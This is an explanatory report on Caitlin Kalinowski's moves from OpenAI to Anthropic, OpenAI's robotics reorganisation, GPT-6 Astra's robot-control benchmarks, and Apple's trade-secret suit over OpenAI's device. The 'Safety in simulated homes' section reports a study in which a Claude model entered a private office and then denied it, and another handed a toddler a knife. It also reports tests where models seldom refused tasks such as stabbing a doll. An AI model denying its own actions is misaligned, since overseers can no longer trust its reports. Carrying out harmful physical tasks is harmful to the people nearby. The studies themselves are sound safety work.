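Axon originally wanted her for her knowledge of VR. Rivers (2019), in *Axon Adds Facebook Exec Caitlin Kalinowski to Board*, reported her appointment that August, while she was running VR hardware at Facebook. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, told Critical Comms that she would contribute to VR training meant to build police officers' empathy. She said she hoped to improve training and the outcomes of officers' encounters with the public.

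Axon sells much more than training. Talent4Boards' *Axon Adds Erika Ayers, Graham Smith and Jeri Williams to its Board* lists Tasers, body cameras, cameras for police cars, software for storing evidence, and tools for running police operations in real time. Axon says it aims to halve gun-related deaths between police and the public before 2033.

Some of Axon's work seems at odds with her resignation. On 2 September 2026 Hawley (2026), a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, wrote to Smith about Axon's automatic licence plate readers, AI surveillance cameras that photograph passing cars and record the time and location of each plate. Hawley is investigating how Axon collects, keeps and shares the data, and wrote that such networks "intrude on the privacy of all Americans". A week earlier he had sent similar questions to Axon's competitor Flock Safety.

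Police in much of the US can search plate records without a warrant, so Kalinowski helps oversee a company whose products may allow surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight. The situations differ because a town council can cancel its police department's cameras, and a plate reader reveals less than a phone. She is also one of nine directors, and Hawley's letter opened an inquiry but made no findings. But the principle she stated in March made no exception for police, and she doesn't seem to have explained publicly how she reconciles it with her board seat.

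Axon also had a dispute over a rushed announcement. In June 2022 Smith proposed putting Taser-armed drones in schools, and nine of the twelve members resigned from Axon's AI ethics board, an advisory panel separate from the board of directors. The panel's members complained that Axon had gone public without properly consulting them, much as Kalinowski later complained about OpenAI. Axon paused the project, and Kalinowski remained a director. What she said about it inside the company isn't public.

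### Her move to Anthropic

Kalinowski joined Anthropic about five months after leaving OpenAI. 钟 reported the move on 11 August and cited The Information and Fortune, two much better-known outlets, so the move itself is reasonably well supported.

Her job there is less certain. According to the anonymous digest Daily News, she joined the technical staff "to conduct research". That would be a change, since OpenAI stressed in March that she wasn't a researcher. Even if the digest is right, the title doesn't show what she works on or whether she manages anyone.

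The Pentagon dispute may explain her move to Anthropic, which had held out for limits on the same two uses she named. Anthropic had also worked with the military, which fits her view that AI has a role in national security. But many people were making the same move for other reasons. 钟 cited a February 2026 report by the data company SignalFire, which found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to join OpenAI. If that date is right, the pattern predates OpenAI's agreement. She may simply have wanted to work on physical AI at a lab that was about to enter the field.

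Anthropic made its first public move into physical AI on 27 August, when it released an early version of its Model Hardware Standard to selected laboratories and manufacturers. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) described the standard as a framework for connecting language models to equipment such as microscopes and robotic arms. Neither Forlini nor Anthropic's announcement mentions Kalinowski.

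She probably had little to do with the first version. Anthropic had developed it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and several outside laboratories had already finished projects with it. She could have worked on it since, but there is no evidence of that.

OpenAI's robotics lab was training a model to produce a robot's movements itself. Anthropic's standard leaves the movements to the machine's existing controls and gives an AI model a common way to operate them. Anthropic described how it works:

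1. A piece of software called a driver translates between the computer and the device, using simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature).
2. The user adds facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, in ordinary language.
3. The driver turns these into a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the model may adjust and which safety limits apply.
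4. The model reads the file, sends commands, checks the results and decides what to do next.

A language model reasons too slowly to control some equipment directly. In one test, Claude moved a laser slightly, used a camera to see where the beam went, and repeated this until it understood the setup. It then wrote a fixed program that aligned the laser without further reasoning.

Anthropic says the standard cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to link instruments on three computers with incompatible software and ran a drug-dosing experiment about three times faster than before. These examples come from Anthropic and its partners, who had an interest in choosing successful ones. The standard also works with other companies' models, so a laboratory could use it with one of OpenAI's.

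Anthropic disclosed that when protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs until researchers told it that the problem was physical. Kalinowski had complained in May that AI tools lacked this sort of physical understanding. Anthropic said it would use the trial period to build safety tests with its partners and strengthen its protections against misuse of AI that controls physical equipment. Kalinowski had said she wanted to do similar work, but no public information connects her to this effort.

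## What happened to OpenAI's robotics team after she left?

Within about a day of Kalinowski's announcement, OpenAI told Engadget that it had no plans to replace her. That reflects only the company's intentions that weekend, but nobody seems to have reported a successor since.

After Kalinowski left, OpenAI spent much of the next six months advertising for people to design gears, motors and sensors, and in October Altman confirmed that it would build a humanoid robot. In November it dissolved the stand-alone Robotics Division and split the staff between two larger groups, saying that its general AI models could now control robots. Tests partly support that claim. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had in mind, beats specialised robot models on average in simulation, but it is slow and bad at anything that needs precise contact. There is almost no evidence that Kalinowski's departure caused any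 of these changes.

### From 11 openings to 27

In March, the month she resigned, OpenAI signed a deal for a 200,000-square-foot (about 18,600 m²) robotics site in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The robotics site may be the second data lab that OpenAI had planned for Richmond.

On 31 May Altman publicly invited engineers to apply for robotics jobs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, he said the team had grown out of Ramesh's world simulation research, which the Sora team had also joined after OpenAI shut down its video app. His account supports OpenAI's statement in March that Ramesh led the robotics group. It also suggests that OpenAI still expected to build a robot's brain on video models.

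OpenAI planned for its first robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure. In the long term, it imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need". Starting with infrastructure makes sense for a company building data centres, because it controls the sites and could keep all the data its robots produce there.

By 19 September, OpenAI's jobs page listed 27 openings under "robotics", up from 11 in May, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026). Another Huxiu writer, 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, counted 19 at the time of Altman's call. The two may have searched differently, but the number grew on either count. The listings described these kinds of work:

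| Area | What OpenAI wanted people to do |
|---|---|
| Actuators | Design custom joints, including the motors, gears and cooling, and build test rigs to measure their torque and wear |
| Sensors | Take cameras, lidar, radar, and motion, proximity and sound sensors from design to production |
| Firmware and control | Write the fast software that runs the joints, detects faults and puts the robot into a safe state |
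| Data collection | Run recording stations at several sites and repair them with almost no downtime |
| Supply chain | Buy machined parts, gears and circuit boards, first for prototypes and later for mass production |
| Safety and law | Make the robots and workplaces safe, and negotiate contracts with suppliers |

OpenAI wanted its own actuators, although it could have bought finished arms if it had only wanted to train robot models. The reason is probably that small mechanical faults limit what any model can do with an arm. If the gears in a robot's shoulder have a tenth of a degree of play, the hand on a 70 cm arm can wander by about 1.2 mm. That doesn't matter when picking up a towel, but it is too much for plugging in a cable.

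In the supply chain listing, OpenAI described itself as "a growing hardware company" and set out a path from research prototypes through new product introduction to high-volume manufacturing. Kalinowski had spent her career doing that work. The September listings split the work covered by her first three job advertisements into much narrower jobs. Some offered a base salary of up to $500,000, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026).

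### Altman's humanoid

In October the host of the Sources podcast asked Altman whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centres. He answered "Both" and added, "We will definitely do a humanoid", according to humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*.

Altman gave the usual argument for a human shape, that people have designed the world's buildings and tools for themselves. Kalinowski had doubted that one humanoid shape could do every job. His plan doesn't quite contradict her, since he also promised robots in other shapes.

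Altman said of a first public demonstration, "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027", according to *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026). He didn't expect humanoids to be a common sight on the streets for several more years, and he expected industry to use them before households did.

*OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Altman wouldn't describe the robot's body, which he called less important than "figuring out the brain". OpenAI's hiring suggests that the body still mattered to the company. Forbes, which humanoid.guide cites, found 19 robotics openings in San Francisco, four of them focused on actuators. Forbes also cited a McKinsey estimate that actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

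OpenAI had announced no prototype, production target or manufacturing partner. A demonstration needs only one robot that works while people watch, so it could come well before the engineering validation test (EVT). Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid about five years after announcing it. The company had missed a target of roughly 10,000 robots in 2025 and had not yet shipped any to customers. Even if OpenAI demonstrates a robot on time, customers could wait a long time for one.

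### The November reorganisation

*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, Fortune, 13 November 2026) reported that the stand-alone team no longer existed, and OpenAI confirmed it. The researchers had joined the company's main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff had moved to the Applied organisation under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

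The change seems to have been sudden. OpenAI had booked a booth at CoRL, a robotics conference in Austin that week, but Shao found it empty and without a logo.

OpenAI said it was trying to speed up its robotics work, not abandon it. At the start of the year, its researchers had assumed that the best approach was to build on video models such as Sora. It then turned out that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly, and the company wanted its robotics researchers working on those. Guanya Shi, who teaches robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably saw robotics as "no longer a special problem", just one more use for a general model, like writing software or reading contracts.

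Shao also cited OpenAI's finances. The company reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and it was trying to close a funding round and preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff the year before to give up "side quests", and OpenAI dropped Sora and other projects to free computing power for more profitable ones. The robotics program had taken in the Sora team, and within months it lost its own independence.

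OpenAI didn't give cost as a reason. Moving researchers to a new manager saves nothing on salaries, and there were no reports of layoffs. Any savings would come from hiring fewer people or from not training a second large model just for robots. Not training a second model fits the technical explanation, because a separate robot model would waste money if the general one could do the job.

The day after Shao's report, *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) quoted OpenAI engineer David Schnurr as saying that the robotics work was continuing and had 15 openings. That is a small share of the more than 800 jobs OpenAI was advertising and fewer than the 27 in September, though Schnurr may have counted differently. 宋 found robotics jobs paying up to $485,000 still listed on 15 November. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced anything further about the group or withdrawn the 2027 target by early December.

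宋 describes the team as 166 days old when it closed, counting from Altman's call for applicants. That count understates the team's age, since OpenAI had been rebuilding it since January 2025.

Some of OpenAI's competitors were spending more on robotics at the time. The robot maker NEURA announced funding of up to $1.4 billion, and Figure arranged to train its models on as many as 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI stayed in the field, unlike in 2020. It kept its hardware staff and its plan for a humanoid, but gave up a separate research team and a leader whose only job was robotics.

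### How a general model moves an arm

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ten weeks before the reorganisation became public. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented it as a general model for work such as software engineering, science and operating a computer. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) called the results after five attempts "astonishingly good". The arm cost about $150, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

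A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images straight into movements, many times a second. A general model works more like someone operating a crane by typing coordinates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave Astra control of a simulated robot with two arms in this way:

1. The software sends Astra the instruction, three camera pictures and numbers for the position, angle and opening of each gripper.
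2. Astra looks at the pictures, estimates where the object is, and writes down where a gripper should go. It might, for example, ask for a height of 0.80 m with the gripper open.
3. Ordinary software checks that the arm can reach that point, calculates the angle of every joint and carries out the movement. This is geometry, and the software learns nothing.
4. The software takes new pictures and tells Astra how far the gripper ended up from its target.
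5. Astra corrects the position or goes on to the next movement. It has up to 100 turns.

Zhang and colleagues gave Astra no depth measurements, so it has to estimate distance from flat images. They also didn't give it ready-made commands such as "pick up the cup", which would have solved part of the problem.

To check that the surrounding software wasn't responsible for Astra's success, they gave the same controls to two other general models. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%, against 22.5% for Astra. In July, researchers at Anthropic had reported that frontier models completed at most 5.5% of the tasks on another benchmark. General models were bad at this until Astra, so OpenAI's plan at the start of the year to build on video models was reasonable.

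Zhang and colleagues didn't train Astra on any robot data, but OpenAI might have. Its data lab had been recording robot arms since early 2025, and the company doesn't seem to have disclosed whether it used those recordings to train Astra. If it did, the robotics team contributed to the result that made a separate robotics team look unnecessary.

Speed is the main practical difference. Figure's Helix model issues 200 commands a second, while 虎嗅网 reported that Astra took 18.56 seconds to make one decision, enough time for Helix to issue about 3,700 commands. The comparison is a little unfair to Astra, since one of its decisions can cover a whole reach across a table. But an object on a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm a second would travel nearly 2 m while Astra decided where to grab it.

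A general model can avoid some of the delay by writing a program that controls the machine, as Claude did when it aligned a laser for Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues had Astra play a simulated piano this way. Astra wrote code that moved two robotic hands 20 times a second, and improved the code between practice runs.

### Good at instructions, bad at contact

Zhang and colleagues ran Astra on all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, with 50 attempts at each task. It succeeded in 472 of the 2,100 attempts, or 22.5%. All 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard scored lower, and the best of them, DM0.5, averaged 19.3%.

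| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's overall lead of 3 percentage points is small. With 2,100 attempts, luck could shift its average by about 2 points either way, so the lead is probably real but could easily be smaller. Zhang and colleagues also helped Astra by giving it a written description of each task and how the benchmark scored it, which the specialised models hadn't received.

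The differences between types of task are much larger. Astra arranged numbered objects to make the largest number in 60% of its attempts, while no specialised model reached 5%. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. It built a tower in one of 50 attempts (2%), compared with 79% for the best specialised model. In one failure, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. Astra often seemed to understand the task but got the height, angle or timing wrong.

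When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra an example of the same task with the objects in different places, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%. With a written example, it fell to 12.9%. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene. In eight pick-up tasks that Astra could already do, it succeeded every time with the camera images upside down, but only three times when the software randomly shifted each movement by about 10 cm.

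Astra did better at Nvidia, where Yang, Khetan and Zhang tested it on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, in a project called *Astranomy*. It succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% with support from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). The leading specialised models scored 51.0%, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (2026).

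Astra comes out ahead in both *Astranomy* and the RoboDojo study. The gap between 22.5% and 74.8% mostly reflects how the benchmarks differ in difficulty. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also put Astra well ahead of existing methods, but found that it often had trouble telling whether it had succeeded or why it had failed.

Robocurve, a group that tests AI models on robots, found the same weakness on a real arm. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. The puzzle piece is harder because it may have only a millimetre to spare, compared with several centimetres for the bowl, and the robot has to feel the piece catch on the edge and adjust. Kalinowski had complained about this problem with AI tools in May, and a much better model still had it four months later.

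Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on physical robots because Astra's commands kept causing unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Putting a pen in a holder once took four hours and cost $55, 虎嗅网 reported. By comparison, the article said, a robot on BMW's production line has 37 seconds to load each part. In simulation, the robot maker Galbot needed 250 calls to Astra, at about 40 seconds each, for 30 seconds of movement on legs (Galbot Team, 2026, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*). The calls took nearly three hours in total, and the simulator had to freeze the robot during them so that it didn't fall over.

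Combining the two kinds of model looks more promising. Galbot had Astra choose the targets and position the gripper, then handed over to a VLA called π0.5 for the movement. Together they succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. π0.5 alone averages about 7% on the full benchmark, but the selected tasks may have been easier, so the true gain is unclear. In another test that 虎嗅网 described, Astra reviewed the movements a VLA proposed before the robot made them, and the success rate rose from 5.8% to 25.8% without retraining.

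OpenAI's technical reason therefore justifies moving its robotics researchers closer to the people who build its general models, but the tests don't support the idea that a general model can replace the rest of a robotics program. Somebody still has to build fast control software, a sense of touch and accurate joints, and the September listings suggest that OpenAI knew this. According to O'Shei's summary, Russ Tedrake of MIT told Fortune that robotics companies working in factories collect data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce.

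Costs and delays will probably fall, as they have for other uses of AI. Precise contact may take longer to improve, because a faster model will still miss a tube if its estimate of the tube's position is off by a centimetre.

### Safety in simulated homes

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026), a December study from Anthropic, cited work by Zhang's and Yang's groups as evidence that Astra had beaten the best VLAs at handling objects. It then tested whether general models behave safely when they control a robot, using five Claude models in six everyday situations.

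The models nearly always responded well when the researchers described a situation in words, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 went into a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected it had.

Handing over the knife is mainly a failure of perception. A model that would never agree to give a toddler a knife can still do so if it fails to recognise the knife or the child. The false denials are more worrying because the model had partly recognised the truth. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so the numbers don't measure how often a household robot would do these things. They do show that a model's good behaviour in a chat window is weak evidence of how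 it will behave when controlling a robot.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and now employs Kalinowski, who isn't among the study's named authors. It also has an interest in persuading people that physical AI needs careful safety work, which it promotes itself as doing. But rivalry is a poor explanation for the study's results, because they reflect poorly on Anthropic's own models and the study doesn't test OpenAI's. Anthropic has also been open about Claude's limits as a robot operator, reporting that its latest models still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely.

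In September, Robocurve asked models from both companies and a specialised robot model, MolmoAct2, to do five dangerous things with real robot arms, such as stabbing a baby doll. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the models explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model rejecting one task. Those counts are hard to reconcile with the headline of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, since 22 refusals would leave at most 93%. The 97% figure may cover only some of the trials.

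Popular AI concluded that a robot needs limits built into the machine because a model's refusals are too unreliable. In September, OpenAI was advertising for people to build such limits, including a lead safety engineer and firmware engineers who would make a robot stop safely after a fault. That work now belongs to Brockman's organisation, while the models that direct the robots belong to Chen's. Companies often divide hardware and research this way, but the two groups will have to agree on who decides when a robot must not follow its model's commands.

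### What can her exit explain?

Her departure probably had little to do with the 2026 expansion. OpenAI had almost certainly started looking for its new site before she resigned, because a company rarely finds and leases 200,000 square feet in a week. She ran hardware and operations, so she may have worked on the search, but there is no evidence either way. The Sora researchers joined the robotics program because OpenAI closed their app.

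The humanoid plan also predated Kalinowski's departure. OpenAI had applied for a trademark covering humanoid robots in January 2025, and Business Insider described the data lab as a step towards a humanoid robot while she was still there. Altman confirmed the plan seven months after she left, but the earlier record makes it unlikely that her doubts about humanoids had held it back.

The hiring is harder to judge because the earliest count of openings dates from May, about two months after she left, so we can't compare it with the number before. Several of the later jobs, in supply chain and running the data lab, cover work she probably did or supervised. OpenAI may have divided her job among several specialists, which would be consistent with its telling Engadget that it didn't plan to replace her. That is a guess, and a growing hardware team would have needed those specialists even if she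 had stayed.

Other factors explain the reorganisation better than her resignation eight months earlier does. OpenAI's stated reason depends on Astra, which came out in September, and the pressure to cut losses affected the whole company. The decision was also mainly about who should develop the robots' AI, work that had been Ramesh's responsibility.

Her absence may have affected the hardware staff more. She had often seen engineering groups misread each other's requirements, so she might have argued for keeping the hardware staff together with the researchers. Nobody has reported that she made this argument, or that the people she recruited left after her. OpenAI also lost someone who had taken several products into mass production, just as it began hiring for that stage. Outsiders can't tell whether her departure has delayed the humanoid, because the only date OpenAI has given is 2027,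 for Altman's "cool demo".

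## What did her exit mean for OpenAI's consumer devices?

Kalinowski's resignation probably had little effect on OpenAI's consumer devices. Other people ran that work, and a month before she left, OpenAI told a court that its first device wouldn't reach customers before the end of February 2027. Press reports describe the device as a portable speaker without a screen, priced above $300. Apple's trade-secrets lawsuit, filed in July 2026, is a more serious threat to the device than her departure.

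### Who has run the device work

The Information reported in September 2023 that Altman and Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, were discussing an AI device. A year later Ive confirmed to The New York Times that he was working on one with OpenAI. His studio, LoveFrom, led the design.

The device engineering went to io, which Tang Tan and other former Apple executives founded in 2024. According to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), Tan worked at Apple for 24 years, and his last role was vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch.

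OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would buy io, reportedly for $6.5 billion, and completed the purchase in July. Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, while LoveFrom stayed independent and kept the design work. Welinder headed the Consumer Hardware Division as vice president and general manager. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained how he and Tan divide their responsibilities. Welinder probably runs the business and Tan the engineering, since Apple describes Tan as overseeing the group that hired scores of its engineers.

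Nobody has publicly named a head of manufacturing, so Tan presumably oversees manufacturing too. Apple says that in 2025 OpenAI engaged two Apple suppliers, Luxshare and Goertek, for components and announced a partnership with Foxconn, which assembles iPhones. But the partnership OpenAI and Foxconn announced that November was for data centre equipment, so it doesn't show who will build the speaker. 张勇毅 (2026), in *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光*, reported that the Chinese lens maker Sunny Optical had won orders for two OpenAI devices, probably for camera modules.

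No public source shows Kalinowski working on any of these devices. OpenAI's statement in The Decoder placed her in the Robotics Division. Court records also suggest she wasn't working on the device, since OpenAI's sworn statements about it came from Tan in 2025 and Welinder in 2026. She may still have advised colleagues informally, which would leave no public trace.

### What the first product is supposed to be

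Most of the details come from The Information and Bloomberg, and OpenAI has confirmed very few of them. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) summarised The Information's February report. Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) covered two later Bloomberg reports in July and August.

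OpenAI itself has disclosed some facts, mainly because of a lawsuit. In June 2025 the audio start-up iyO sued over the name "io", which sounds identical to its own. To show that the products were different, Tan told the court that the device was neither in-ear nor wearable (Fortune, 2025).

| Detail | Original source | Confirmed by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker with a camera | The Information, February 2026 | No |
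| Portable, with a battery, no screen and parts that move by themselves | Bloomberg, July 2026 | No |
| Doughnut shape, about the size of a hockey puck, in metal | Bloomberg, August 2026 | No |
| Price of $300 to $400 | Bloomberg, August 2026 | No |
| Neither in-ear nor wearable | Tan's court declaration, 2025 | Yes |
| Not sold under the name "io" | Welinder's court declaration, February 2026 | Yes |

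According to Bloomberg's July report, the speaker will control household appliances, play music, answer questions and respond to messages. It will also read personal information such as emails to learn about its owner. People inside OpenAI reportedly call it a computer built for AI. Its moving parts are meant to make it seem alive. Bloomberg reported in August that they move when the speaker responds and that lights come on when it is listening.

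张勇毅 argued that the camera is the important difference from older smart speakers. A device with only microphones has to wait until someone talks to it, while one with a camera might detect that its owner has come home and offer a reminder. But people have to accept a machine that turns by itself and watches their home.

张勇毅 reported a planned price of $200 to $300 about a week before Bloomberg reported $300 to $400. The planned price may have risen, or the two may have had different sources.

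Reports of other devices are less definite. The Information said OpenAI was also developing a smart lamp and considering glasses. Reports in January described earbuds code-named Sweetpea. The supply chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo has described a phone, which 张勇毅 said would enter mass production in the first half of 2027. OpenAI has confirmed only that it is developing what its October court filing called "a new family of devices designed for the AI era".

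OpenAI has already sold one piece of hardware, a $230 keypad for controlling its coding agent. The keypad, called the Codex Micro, reached customers in July 2026. OpenAI made it with Work Louder, a small keyboard company, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI can mass-produce a product of its own.

### The delay came before she left

Some of OpenAI's launch dates refer to showing the device and others to shipping it. In January 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "on track" to unveil the device in the second half of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). He didn't promise to sell it by then. HotHardware's *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Finally Has A Launch Timeframe* noted that he had also called this only the "most likely" timing.

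In a 9 February filing in the iyO case, OpenAI stated that the device would not ship before the end of February 2027 and that it had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026).

| When | Who | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | io's promotional video | Would share its work in 2026 |
| 19 January 2026 | Lehane | Unveiling in the second half of 2026 |
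| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI's court filing | No shipping before the end of February 2027 |
| 20 February 2026 | The Information | Launch in early 2027 |
| **7 March 2026** | **Kalinowski announces her resignation** | |
| Late July 2026 | 张勇毅 | Launch in early 2027 |
| 6 August 2026 | Bloomberg | Launch in 2027 |

The filing sets only the earliest possible date, so OpenAI could ship in June 2027 without contradicting it. OpenAI also had a reason to choose a late date, because it was trying to persuade the judge that iyO didn't urgently need protection and had offered to postpone that question until 2027. But giving a false date in a court filing would be a serious risk for the sake of a name OpenAI had already dropped, and The Information's report eleven days later was consistent with the filing's date.

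MacRumors reported that OpenAI originally aimed to ship the device by the end of 2026. If so, the schedule had slipped by at least two months while Kalinowski still worked there. Tom's Hardware Italia (2026) wrote that in late 2025 people close to the project had raised fears of a delay, and that the team was struggling with basic technical problems.

The schedule also looks ordinary by Kalinowski's figures. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had finished a first prototype. If that was the early build, three or four builds remained, at roughly three to five months each. They would end between August 2026 and July 2027, and the end of February 2027 is near the middle of that range.

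Bloomberg's August date of "2027" is vaguer than "early 2027", but it isn't evidence of another delay. The timing of the unveiling is more doubtful. OpenAI doesn't seem to have shown the speaker by early December, which left less than four weeks to meet Lehane's forecast. If OpenAI missed it, that delay would have come after Kalinowski left, though Complex had already said in February that it was unclear whether the forecast still stood.

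### Apple's accusations and OpenAI's answer

A trade secret is valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who had left Apple for OpenAI in January. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Here are the wildest claims in Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Apple did not sue Ive. Kalinowski, who left Apple more than 13 years earlier, isn't a defendant either.

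Apple's main allegations are these:

- Liu kept an Apple laptop and exploited a login bug to reach Apple's network folders. He downloaded dozens of confidential hardware files while developing hardware for OpenAI.
- Tan told job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "Actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell".
- OpenAI or its partners had one of Apple's suppliers carry out a secret metal-finishing technique, after misleading the supplier into thinking Apple had agreed.

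In August, Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that California allows a company to hire even hundreds of people from a competitor. He said OpenAI would have a problem if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them (Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026)).

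OpenAI denies having or wanting any of Apple's secrets. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), the company said Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. It also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help with their work after he had left. In one group conversation in March, a participant called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

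The messages make Liu look less like a thief and more like a former colleague whom people kept consulting. But they don't rebut the most serious allegation, which concerns files he downloaded alone over several weeks.

Apple had said that OpenAI never replied to a warning in February. OpenAI published emails showing that Apple's outside lawyer mistakenly thanked OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, for a phone call that had been with someone else. Chang complained to Apple the same evening. The emails also show that he had received a letter about former employees keeping Apple's information. His published reply addressed the lawyer's conduct but not the letter.

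### Where the case stands

On 3 August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction that would bar OpenAI, Tan and Liu from obtaining, using or disclosing Apple's confidential information until the court decides the case (Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026)). Three days later OpenAI published its motion to dismiss the suit, arguing that an innocent explanation of Tan's conduct was at least as plausible as Apple's. Apple replied that when both explanations are plausible, the case has to go ahead, according to MacRumors (2026).

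The dispute grew more bitter at the end of August. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the allegations a "witch hunt" and Apple accused it of destroying evidence.

On October 13, Judge Edward Davila gave Apple part of what it wanted. He ordered OpenAI to hand over some records quickly and allowed Apple's lawyers to question three people under oath, along with representatives of OpenAI and io. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) noted that the order didn't decide whether Apple's allegations were true.

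At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction but called Apple's proposal to inspect every device and storage system holding its secrets a "huge ask". Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) also reported that OpenAI accused an employee who had returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found nothing to support this.

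OpenAI agreed that day not to use the disputed information while the case continues (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). It also agreed to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (iClarified's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]* (2026)).

On 28 October, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported another order, this one for details of how OpenAI recruits and how its employees use devices and tools. By early December, the court seems not to have ruled on the injunction or on OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

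### Could the lawsuit stop the launch?

The injunction Apple requested would stop OpenAI from using certain information, but not from selling a speaker. If OpenAI is telling the truth, it could obey the order without changing anything. It has already promised not to use the information, but that may not be enough to avoid an injunction. In the iyO case, OpenAI told the court that it had given up the name "io", but a different judge issued an injunction in April. Her reasons, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), included eight trademark applications for similar names, filed by a company whose connection to OpenAI the defendants hadn't explained.

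Replacing a disputed manufacturing process could cost much more than dropping a name before any packaging is printed, which costs very little. Bloomberg described the speaker's body as high-quality metal, and Apple alleges that OpenAI obtained a secret metal finish. Nobody has shown that the speaker uses that finish. If it does, and the court forbids it, OpenAI would need another finish, perhaps another supplier, and new tests for wear. If that took one extra build of three to five months, a launch planned for the end of February 2027 would move to between late May and late July.

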